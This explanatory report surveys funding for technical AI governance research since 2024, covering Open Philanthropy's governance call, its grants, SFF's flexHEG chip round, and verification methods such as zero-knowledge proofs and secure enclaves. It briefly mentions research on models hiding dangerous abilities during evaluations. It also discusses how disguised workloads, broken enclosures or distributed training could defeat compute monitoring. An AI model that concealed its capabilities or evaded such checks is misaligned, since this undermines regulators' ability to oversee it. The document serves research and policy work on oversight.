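# Funding programmes for technical AI governance research since 2024

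## What is technical AI governance research, and how is it funded?

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and processes through which people make and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists and political scientists do much of the work, but some of it needs engineers. For example, a government that orders companies to report large training runs needs a way to identify them, and a regulator that demands an independent audit needs a way for auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it. Technical AI governance research develops such methods, and since 2024 some funders have begun to invite applications for it by name.

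*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a catalogue by 33 authors for technical researchers and research funders, gives the usual definition of the field: "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related subjects. Because the work must support governance, research that makes a model safer is AI safety research and enters the field only where governance relies on it. For example, a filter that stops a model from giving dangerous answers is a safety measure, but a method for outsiders to confirm that the company has switched the filter on belongs to technical AI governance.

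The boundary between technical AI governance and AI safety is not sharp. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their chapter on security overlaps with AI safety. *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei's proposal for a 2026 meeting at a leading machine learning conference, lists safeguards as an example of the field's work, alongside evaluations and access controls. Any estimate of the field's total funding therefore depends on where the boundary is drawn.

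Reuel and colleagues see three uses for such research. First, it can identify where governments need to step in. For instance, tracking progress in video generation can help people predict the risk of convincing fakes more accurately. Second, it can help officials judge measures already proposed, since the choice between making companies register and making them disclose, or between checks in advance and penalties afterwards, may depend on technical detail. Third, it can make new measures possible. Outside auditors often have only "black-box" access, meaning they can question a model and read its answers but can't see its inner workings. Tests that were reliable under that condition would allow much more thorough third-party audits.

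Many of these tools do not exist yet, and Reuel and colleagues do not promise that they will work. Some could also do harm. For example, hardware monitoring that exposes a secret training run could also let a government spy on people who use the same hardware lawfully.

### Six capacities, four targets

The catalogue sorts its open problems by capacity and target. Capacities are what people who govern AI need to be able to do. Targets are the parts of AI they act on: data, compute (chips and other hardware), models and algorithms, and deployment (systems in use). The catalogue pairs four capacities (assessment, access, verification and security) with each target. The other two, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring, apply across all targets.

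| Capacity | Meaning | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what AI systems can do and how they affect society | When a model shows no dangerous skill in a test, it may lack the skill, or the test may have failed to draw it out |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models, data and usage records | It is unclear what auditors can learn from partial access to a model, and how far each extra degree of access raises the risk of theft |
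| Verification | Checking a specific claim about an AI system | To prove which data went into a model, a developer may have to show the checker the data, the code and the model itself |
| Security | Keeping unauthorised people from using, stealing or altering systems | Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it for harmful ends, and methods to prevent this are new and unproven |
| Operationalisation | Turning legal and ethical aims into technical requirements | Rules treat the amount of computing used in training as a sign of risk, yet small models can outperform larger ones |
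| Ecosystem monitoring | Following the AI industry and its effects | Public databases of AI incidents rely on public sources such as news articles, and so probably miss many failures |

Because of the problem in the first row, a law that requires companies to pass a behavioural test gives regulators less assurance than it seems to. Such tests can show that a model is able to do at least a certain amount of harm, but not that it can do no more. The capacities can also conflict, because every researcher with deep access to a model is one more person who might leak it.

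### From a treaty limit to a research problem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, has drafted a treaty under which states would limit the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban any run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, and to require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed cap. No state has signed a similar agreement, but a milder US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until its repeal in January 2025 (Rahman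 and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

The arithmetic behind such a limit is simple:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second on each chip × seconds of training

A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. The developer knows how many chips it used, how fast they ran and for how long. A foreign inspector may know none of this for certain, and even a correct total would not show whether the chips were used to train one large model, train twenty small ones or answer customers' questions. The inspector could find out by reading the code, the data and the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Few companies or states would allow this, because anyone who copied the weights would have the model.

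So the treaty needs a way to measure training compute without seeing the developer's secrets. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer identifies the matching record, and the two sides check together that the recorded training would have produced those weights. To protect its secrets, the developer gives the inspectors hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit it to a file's contents without revealing them. Governments also track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can train on hardware the inspectors don't know about.

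Shavit presented this as a way to isolate unsolved problems, several of which are still on the list that Reuel and colleagues drew up a year later. Training involves randomness, so an honest repetition may not match the original. The repetition has to run on a neutral computer that both sides trust. The checks also have to be affordable for the largest models, for which even a partial repetition is expensive.

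Rahman and Tajdari have since addressed part of the problem with a classifier that uses only readings Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and utilisation, without access to the data or the weights. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method assumes that the chips' owner cannot falsify the readings. It also answers only part of the question raised by the treaty, because it recognises training but does not add up how much has taken place.

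Better measurement at known sites may not be enough, because developers could train models elsewhere. In a simulation described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, a developer could pass 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware by spreading training over many clusters too small to trigger any monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus on watching declared facilities and give less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down first in the search for hidden chips, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

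*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and could offer some assurance with little preparation. The other three rely on technology: security features in chips, taps on the networks between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round all three of these technologies until research makes substantial progress. They list research funding among the things still missing, and suggest AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US military's research agency, as possible sources.

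### Who paid before 2024

Researchers were doing this kind of work before 2024, as Shavit's design shows, but they had no common name for it. Reuel and colleagues searched two large databases of academic papers for titles or abstracts that combined "technical" with AI and governance or regulation, and found none. Funders had no established term to use in a call for proposals, and much of the money came from sources with broader purposes.

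The acknowledgements of *Open Problems* list support for nine of its authors: a doctoral studentship from a British research council, fellowships at Stanford, awards from the US National Science Foundation, money from the Sloan Foundation and Google, a grant from OpenAI's programme on the safety of superhuman AI, and an award from the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture. Three of the nine thank Open Philanthropy, a large American philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. No entry mentions a scheme for technical AI governance. One paper is a small sample, but the mixture is consistent with a field that was funded by general scholarships, ordinary science grants and individual gifts. In a policy brief attached to the paper, Reuel and colleagues instead asked for open calls for technical AI governance research that would draw on expertise in neighbouring fields.

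### Forms of funding

In a call for proposals, or request for proposals (RFP), a funder states publicly what work it wants and who may apply. Many calls start with an expression of interest (EOI), a short first application that saves both sides time on proposals unlikely to succeed. Coefficient Giving advised applicants to its AI governance RFP, which closed in January 2026, to spend no more than an hour on the EOI. Those who passed usually wrote a full proposal, which the funder expected to take two to six hours.

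The most common type of funding is a project grant, which pays for a defined piece of work. General support goes to an organisation, which may spend it as it chooses. Coefficient Giving held requests for general support to a higher standard and wanted to see a record of successful work, which new groups in a young field will struggle to show. A fellowship pays a person, typically for some months of research or training, often with a mentor.

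Companies can also receive non-dilutive grants, in which the funder takes no shares. An investor normally does take shares, which reduces the founders' stake. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered non-dilutive grants to companies in a 2024 round on AI hardware that was also open to charities and individuals.

Under a procurement contract, a public body pays a supplier to deliver a specified product or service, so the supplier has less freedom than a grant-holder to follow an unexpected result. Government buyers also call their tenders "requests for proposals", so readers cannot tell from a document's title alone whether it is for a grant or a contract.

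The timing of payment can matter as much as the form. The British government's AI Security Institute pays Challenge Fund grants at the end of the project, once it has approved a final report, although it may agree to earlier instalments for work already done. A small nonprofit may not be able to cover the costs until then, though a university usually can.

### Dedicated, inclusive and adjacent schemes

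Funding programmes for technical AI governance can be divided into three types by what the funder says it will pay for. A dedicated call funds only technical AI governance work. An inclusive call covers a broader area and names technical AI governance as one of its subjects. An adjacent programme does not name the field but supports some work useful to it. This division is finer than simply counting funders that use the field's name, which would leave out a good deal of relevant money, or counting everyone who funds something useful to the field, which would take in much of AI safety.

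SFF's 2024 round was a dedicated call for proposals on hardware-enabled governance, meaning mechanisms in AI chips that help verify or limit how people use the chips. SFF expected to distribute between $1 million and $4 million, all of which counts as funding for technical AI governance research.

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals covered technical AI governance and five other subjects: policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The total paid out under such a broad call overstates the funding for technical AI governance, and the only way to tell by how much is to look at the individual grants.

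The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund is an adjacent programme. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for unsolved questions in AI safety and security, such as how to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. The institute tells applicants that their results may support its advice on AI policy and international governance, but it does not ask for technical AI governance as such. The institute's Systemic Safety Grants, which went to 20 projects on the risks of AI in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, are also adjacent. Readers have to judge project by project which of this work counts as technical AI governance, so two careful readers could reach different totals.

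## What did Open Philanthropy's AI governance call ask for and fund?

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, opened its AI governance call on 17 July 2024 with a notice by staff member Julian Hazell, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024). Anyone in any country could apply, either independently or from a university, nonprofit or company. The funder set no limit on the number or size of grants and kept the call open for 18 months.

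### What applicants could propose

Technical AI governance was one of six subjects. Coefficient Giving defined it as work on "technical mechanisms that improve the efficacy or feasibility of AI governance interventions", together with technical questions whose answers could inform governance decisions. It gave five examples:

- compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips and data centres it needs
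- model evaluations
- technical safety and security standards for AI developers
- cybersecurity for model weights
- "privacy-preserving transparency mechanisms", which show outsiders something about a model without exposing the developer's secrets

This is close to the definition by Reuel and colleagues, but the six subjects overlapped. Coefficient Giving also listed model evaluations as an example of company policy, and a researcher working on treaty verification could reasonably have chosen international governance. Applicants could name several subjects. So the funder's own labels would not cleanly separate the technical grants from the rest.

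The main restriction was on the kind of harm, as Open Philanthropy wanted work with major relevance to global catastrophes. In a footnote to the call, Coefficient Giving gave the examples of AI systems that permanently disempower or kill humanity, AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and technological change fast enough to destabilise global institutions. A method for measuring whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would have met this requirement, but a method for auditing a hiring tool for racial bias probably would not, even though it is technical AI governance by Reuel and colleagues' definition.

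Within that limit, Open Philanthropy was flexible about the form of the work. Its examples of research it might have funded included a study of how much computing AI developers use, a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, and *Secure, Governable Chips*, a proposal for security features in AI hardware. It would also consider work other than research papers, such as a database of AI incidents, rewards for people who find security flaws, or a tool for monitoring AI capabilities. It was willing to fund projects inside companies but expected to do so rarely, which matters because the field includes chip design.

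### How Open Philanthropy chose

Staff judged expressions of interest mainly on the project's theory of change (a plausible account of how it would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe), the applicant's track record, and the applicant's judgement in making decisions under uncertainty. At the full-proposal stage, staff examined these again and also considered the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Applicants had to identify the main ways the project could fail or do harm and rank them sensibly, but they did not have to show that it was free of risk.

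For research projects, Open Philanthropy preferred leaders who had a record of good work and were based at an established institution, such as a think tank or university laboratory. It also accepted newcomers with a well-defined project, especially if they had named advisers with relevant experience.

A first grant was usually between $200,000 and $2 million a year, for one or two years. If the project went well, Open Philanthropy would consider renewing the grant, possibly at a larger scale. It preferred that other funders support projects below $200,000 a year, but would consider projects they had already turned down.

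Most applicants could expect a reply to their expression of interest within a week, and nearly all within three, though usually without feedback. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide whether to investigate a full proposal within three weeks of receiving it. It describes its general process for investigations as one staff member talking to the applicant, requesting documents, consulting other people and writing up the case for the grant before an internal decision. Larger grants are examined more closely. Applicants could also let Open Philanthropy share their proposals with more than 20 other donors, who together were likely to give over $50 million to the area in 2024. These donors did not act on most of the recommendations they received.

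By 16 October 2024, three months after the call opened, Open Philanthropy had received more applications than its staff had time to handle. It kept the call open but raised its bar, and warned that it would reject some proposals it would previously have taken forward.

### Which grants came through the call

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, says in its short published grant records that some grants came through the governance call. One went to Daniel Kang, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, for research on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Another is recorded in *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*, although that project is about international policy and is not technical.

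Open Philanthropy made another grant for Kang's work, on zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits, probably through this call. The funder doesn't name a call in its description of the grant, but the subject matches its example of privacy-preserving transparency, and the grant dates from early 2025, when the call was open.

Good Ventures mentions no call in its records of three larger grants. One paid for audit software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. Another, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, funded a new university programme. The third, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, funded a think tank, IAPS, that works on compute governance among other subjects.

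| Recipient | Purpose | Sum and date | Through the call? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kang | Understanding AI benchmarks | $680,000 over two years | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Endowment | International AI governance and leading AI companies | $443,732 over two years, April 2025 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| University of Illinois | Zero-knowledge proofs for audits | $615,000 over two years, early 2025 | Probably | Open Philanthropy |
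| OpenMined | Software and secure enclaves for evaluating advanced models | $10,943,400 over two years, after September 2023 | No indication | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | A new technical AI governance programme | $5,423,018 over four years, March 2025 | No indication | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | General support | $11,510,081 over two years, April 2025 | No indication | Good Ventures |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | General support | $2,995,207 in two grants, February 2025 | No indication | Open Philanthropy |

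The three grants that came through the call, or probably did, total about $1.7 million, compared with about $27.9 million for the grants to OpenMined, Oxford and IAPS. The table doesn't list everything the call funded, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, counting only the call would miss most of the money in the table that bears on technical AI governance. The three smaller grants were also at the bottom of the usual range, at about $220,000 to $340,000 a year.

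Kang's grants show that the call a project was funded through reveals little about the project's subject. Besides the two grants in the table, Kang received $265,000 in April 2025 to build tests of how well AI agents can hack computer systems. Good Ventures attributes that grant to a different call, on benchmarks for AI agents, in *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. All three projects involve measuring or auditing AI models, and the same funder paid for all of them.

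### Zero-knowledge proofs for audits

An auditor with only black-box access cannot be sure which model is answering the questions, but a developer that hands over the weights risks having them stolen. The grants to Illinois and OpenMined support two different approaches to this problem.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the developer would first publish a hash of the weights, which commits the developer to one exact model. The auditor would then send test questions. The developer would run the model on its own computers and return each answer with a proof that the committed model had produced it. If the developer had used a safer model for the test, it could not produce a valid proof. The auditor would check the proofs without receiving the weights.

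This is possible because a model's answer comes from a very long series of additions and multiplications. In one common family of proofs, the developer encodes the whole series, including the weights, as polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 5). The developer constructs them so that a certain equation between polynomials holds for every value of x only if every step of the calculation was correct. After the developer has committed to the polynomials, the auditor picks a random value of x and asks for the results at that value.

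One random check is enough because two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x in them) can agree at no more than d values of x. If the auditor chooses from p possible values, then:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ d / p

With a degree of one million and 2^64 possible values, the chance is about 1 in 18 trillion. The developer also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the results it shares reveal nothing about the weights.

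The main obstacle is that making a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the largest models already need a great deal. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to prove facts about training, such as the number of operations a training run used. One applicant on Manifund, a site where researchers look for donors, plans to work on this at Sorbonne Université in Paris (*Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*). The applicant thinks the most likely way to fail is to find only protocols that are robust but need too much computing, or efficient but open to attack.

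Even a proof that took little compute would show only which model gave the answers in an audit. It would not show that customers get the same model unless the developer also supplied proofs for a sample of ordinary use. And if the auditor's questions failed to draw out a dangerous skill, the proof would confirm only that the right model did not show it.

### Secure enclaves for evaluations

OpenMined relies on hardware to protect the weights. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that protects data and code even from the operator of the machine. An evaluation in an enclave would typically go like this:

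1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test and on the results it may release.
2. The developer supplies the weights and the auditor supplies the test questions, both encrypted.
3. The processor measures the program loaded into the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check that it is the program they agreed on.
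4. Only then do they release the keys that let the enclave decrypt the weights and the questions.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results, such as a score.

The auditor can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. Keeping the questions secret is also useful, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and because some questions about weapons are too dangerous to share. OpenMined's grant also pays for work with PySyft, its software for running analyses on data or models that the analyst cannot see.

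Open Philanthropy had backed this approach before the governance call, with $6 million for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI systems while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property (*OpenMined Software for AI Audits*). In an early sign of practical use, OpenMined has run a pilot with the AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, according to *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on how developers and evaluators could agree on terms. The case study presents the pilot as a step towards technical feasibility, so the pilot is not yet evidence that models can be audited this way routinely.

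An enclave runs a model at close to normal speed, avoiding the slowdown of zero-knowledge proofs. But both sides must trust the company that made the chip, and trust that nobody can break into the enclave or infer its contents from signals such as timing and power use. A company and its auditor may accept that, but two rival states probably would not, since the state that owned the machine would have plenty of time and physical access to attack it. Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than on the chip, which makes them attractive for treaties if researchers can make them fast enough.

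### Money for whole organisations

Much of the funder's support for this field goes to institutes that also do other work. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a grant of $3,011,895 to IAPS in January 2024, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* records another $828,049. Together with the 2025 grant in the table, IAPS received about $15.4 million in 16 months. IAPS studies compute governance, which is partly technical, but also AI policy and international governance. GovAI likewise researches AI governance in general. Both received general support, so the grant records do not show how much went to technical work.

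General support lets an institute keep engineers and policy specialists together between projects, which helps technical AI governance because the work needs both groups to know each other's problems. Open Philanthropy gave RAND, which published the verification study by Baker and colleagues, even more freedom. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* describes a $6 million gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, which he assigned to the centre. A member of Open Philanthropy's governance team recommended the gift, which followed earlier support in July 2024.

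Other grants were narrower. Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks* reports $200,000 for developing standards, which is part of what Reuel and colleagues call operationalisation. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its grants, includes $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for an initiative on export controls for AI chips. It also lists $4,132,488 in general support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and $3.6 million for research on AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rules based on the amount of computing used in training depend on this kind of data.

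### Why the call closed

Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said it was pleased with what it had funded and expected to give more to AI governance in 2026, but wanted its staff to spend more of their time finding and filling critical gaps themselves.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, explained its grantmaking more fully in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The team considers proposals, renews and expands grants to organisations it already supports, and creates new organisations. To create one, staff identify something missing, recruit a founder to build it and help the project start quickly. Muehlhauser said the team wanted to see dozens of projects, including better technology for verifying agreements and more specialised third-party auditors. Many gaps had drawn no good applications, and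 waiting for applications looked worse as Muehlhauser came to expect transformative AI sooner.

Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two methods, and the team did not have enough staff time to also keep the call open, as Muehlhauser would have preferred. The staff shortage was severe for an organisation of this size. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. He said that when the team hired one person fewer, money often sat unused for another year. Coefficient Giving still had to extend its job application deadline because too few people had applied.

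### Open calls or direct approaches?

Coefficient Giving's own experience includes good evidence for open calls. In early 2025 it ran an open call for technical AI safety, or research on making AI systems themselves safe. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and it listed 21 research areas and marked its favourites. Applicants first submitted 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the call helped raise the funder's spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The funder had also simplified its approval process so staff could move faster.

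That call was adjacent to technical AI governance, and Coefficient Giving referred governance projects to the other call. But some of it was directly useful to regulators. One research area covered tests of whether a model can hide dangerous abilities during an evaluation. A model that did so would undermine any law that relied on such evaluations.

Differences between the two calls may explain why only the governance call became unmanageable. The safety call had a closing date, so staff could plan for a burst of work, and applicants could see from its detailed list what would probably fail. The governance call had no closing date and covered topics ranging from chip security to antitrust law. Demand for safety funding may also have been easier to meet, since many machine learning researchers could start a useful project with a modest grant. The comparison suggests that a well-prepared open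 call can distribute a lot of money quickly, but it does not show that one on governance would have done equally well.

Open calls also reach people the funder does not know, with ideas it would not have had. Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He notes that many of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees did not look important at first. One of them, the training programme MATS, was a side project by a few students when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. A funder looking for a founder to carry out its own plan could easily have missed it.

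A funder that recruits through its own contacts may also keep finding the same sort of person. When Muehlhauser explained that recent graduates could become grantmakers, he named four team members as examples, and a commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The comment was about hiring, not grants, but people who search for founders will tend to start with their own networks.

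Another commenter, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for SFF, argued that grantmaking need not take so much work. SFF's temporary staff investigate for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. The commenter named five that could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour. The commenter also asked why Coefficient Giving could not use SFF's method if it works.

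Muehlhauser answered that an organisation can have a budget gap for several reasons. It may want to depend less on one funder, its extra spending may be useful but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, its need for money may be recent, or it may be waiting for staff to look at its case. The first two are good reasons for a funder to hold back. The other two are mostly about staff time, and the commenter has a point there, because a faster and rougher method would help.

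The case for approaching people directly is that some projects will not arrive as applications. An independent auditor with secure facilities, or a team that can build and attack verification hardware, needs a founder, specialised staff and several years of money before it can show any results. A professor can write up a good idea for a proof system in a few hours, but only someone already willing to run a whole institution can propose one that way. Berger writes that many of the funder's best grants came about only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less set up the organisation themselves, and that these grants ended up far above its usual standard. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, an earlier appeal for a recruiter to support this work, Muehlhauser said that the team had done it several times with great success. These are the funder's judgements of its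 own projects, and neither Berger nor Muehlhauser compares them with similar projects that came through a call.

For technical AI governance, the choice between an open call and recruiting a team depends on the stage of the work. Nobody yet knows which verification methods will survive a determined attack, so it makes sense to use an open call to let many researchers propose methods, and to fund several. Once a method works in the laboratory, someone has to turn it into a service that governments and companies can rely on, and a funder that recruits a strong team is better placed to achieve that. Much of the field was still at the first stage in 2026, which is a reason to regret the closure even if the funder used the time well.

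### The 2026 expansion

Coefficient Giving has meanwhile become a much larger funder. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written shortly after August 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

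The funder does not name governance in that category, so the $1 billion is not a measure of funding for technical AI governance. The largest grant it mentions, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

The published figures do not show where governance spending is counted. Coefficient Giving says in a 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, that its AI governance and policy team directed over $140 million in 2025. That total covers policy research, advocacy and training as well as "technical governance (e.g. evaluations, verification mechanisms)", with no separate figure for the technical part. If technical safety received $157 million of the $351 million, $194 million was left for security and fieldbuilding. The governance team's $140 million could be wholly,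 partly or not at all within that remainder.

One large grant in the 2026 expansion is clearly relevant to the field. Muehlhauser and a colleague recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than twice what the funder had given it in the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, expand its data and benchmarking work, and study the economics of AI. Much of this work fits Reuel and colleagues' category of ecosystem monitoring, but the grant renews support for an established organisation and does not create opportunities for newcomers.

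Newcomers can apply to Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched at the same time to find people who will start ambitious AI safety projects. It combines the two approaches by using an open call to create new organisations. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. Several of these comparisons are to governance institutions, so a founder who wanted to build a specialised auditor would have a natural case for funding.

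Coefficient Giving promises a rapid decision after a conversation with the applicant, and offers early funding with the chance to return for more at any time. It does not expect to answer everyone, and to keep the numbers manageable it automatically rejects submissions that have no direct link to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems identify as AI-generated. Project Tailwind is a poor substitute for the governance call in one respect, because a researcher who wants two years of funding to study zero-knowledge proofs may not want to found anything.

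When Coefficient Giving closed the governance call, it said it would probably open more calls on the subject but had not decided when. A call it opened in 2026 offers $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing in a world changed by AI, with particular attention to poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) lists policy development among the work the call will support, but the call's subject is far from verification or audits. Technical AI governance remains part of the governance team's plans. In a 2026 job advertisement, Coefficient Giving sought an AI information security specialist whose responsibilities would include secure access for auditors and the security of systems for verifying international agreements.

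## How did a 2024 round choose projects for verifiable AI chips?

In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered money to people who would help develop one device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. This was much narrower than Open Philanthropy's governance call, which invited almost any idea that could make an AI catastrophe less likely. A flexHEG is a secure processor that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with an AI chip and checks that the chip's work complies with agreed rules. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) set out the full design. Two of its four authors worked at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. A shorter memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), summarised the idea for applicants and funders.

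### How a flexHEG works

A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, specialised chips that do AI calculations. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the secure processor. All data going in or out would pass through the secure processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. An interlock would extend this control to instructions, so the accelerator could execute only those the secure processor had let through.

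Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, as MIRI has proposed. The secure processors could enforce the limit like this:

1. They fill the new model's weights with random numbers, so that the developer cannot bring in earlier training uncounted.
2. Each secure processor counts the operations its own accelerator performs.
3. When an accelerator sends a result to another, its secure processor attaches a signed receipt for all the computing behind that result.
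4. The secure processor at the other end checks the signature and adds up the receipts.
5. If combining the results would take the total above 10^24, it blocks the operation.

Adding up receipts can count the same operations twice. For example, two results might each have a receipt for 6 × 10^23 operations, including 4 × 10^23 from the same earlier result. The receipts sum to 12 × 10^23, which is over the limit, but the chips have done only 8 × 10^23 operations. Accelerators in a training run share results constantly, so this error would grow quickly. Petrie and colleagues list double counting among their open research questions.

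The same secure processors could also require safety tests at set points in training, or encrypt the finished weights so that only approved flexHEG chips could run the model. Encrypting the weights would also make the model much harder to steal.

Rival states could use this system only if each trusted the secure processor. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing its design so that experts could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when the outputs of two match, so that one chip with a hidden back door could not control the result.

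### Changing the rules

Nobody knows which rules AI will need in ten years, so the rules are in the secure processor's firmware, which is software that the parties can replace. The secure processor accepts a new version only if at least k of n authorised parties have signed it. Any k parties can then change the rules, and a smaller group can sometimes stop them:

parties needed to block a change = n − k + 1

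With five governments and a threshold of three, any three can impose or block a rule. If the threshold is five, nobody can impose a rule on an unwilling government, but a single government can block an urgent correction.

A chip's owner could escape a new rule by not installing it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that each chip should need a fresh licence regularly, for example every three months, and stop working without one. Short licences bring new rules into force sooner but are more trouble for operators. They also give whoever signs the licences power over owners, because the signer could tighten the rules a little at each renewal. As protection against this, owners could always go back to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, such as a cap on how many chips can work together.

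### Detecting tampering

An owner who could open the enclosure and disconnect the secure processor would have an unrestricted chip. In one version of the enclosure, a fine wire mesh surrounds the hardware, and sensors continuously measure the mesh's resistance. Drilling through the wall damages the wire and changes the resistance, which causes the system to erase its secret keys and permanently disable the accelerator, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses inside it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the chip is unplugged, and if the battery also fails, the system treats that as an attack.

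IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines, already sold enclosures with the highest rating under an American security standard, but these protected cryptographic processors, which produce much less heat than AI chips. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt accelerator behind two centimetres of solid copper would run 42°C hotter than the outside of the copper. Thicker walls or poorer conductors would increase the difference, so a practical enclosure may need liquid cooling inside it. Encrypting all the traffic between accelerators would use roughly 3% of the computing power of an Nvidia H100.

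The biggest uncertainty is whether a state could break the enclosures anyway. SFF did not require protection that no state could ever defeat. It wanted attacks to be too expensive to repeat on the tens of thousands of chips that a leading model needs. If p is the price of a chip, c the cost of attacking it and s the chance of success, then on average:

cost of one unrestricted chip = (p + c) / s

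If a chip cost $30,000, an attack cost $20,000 and one attack in five succeeded (all invented figures), each unrestricted chip would cost $250,000, and 10,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion. A rich state could still pay that. The defence also depends on the attack staying difficult, because a cheap method that worked every time would reduce the cost to little more than the price of the chips.

### Why check rules on the chip?

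Other proposals, including Shavit's, rely on outsiders knowing where chips are or what they are doing. SFF hoped that checking compliance on the chip itself would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. A state might see any of these as a strategic threat. For example, a list of all its AI chips and their locations would be valuable to its enemies.

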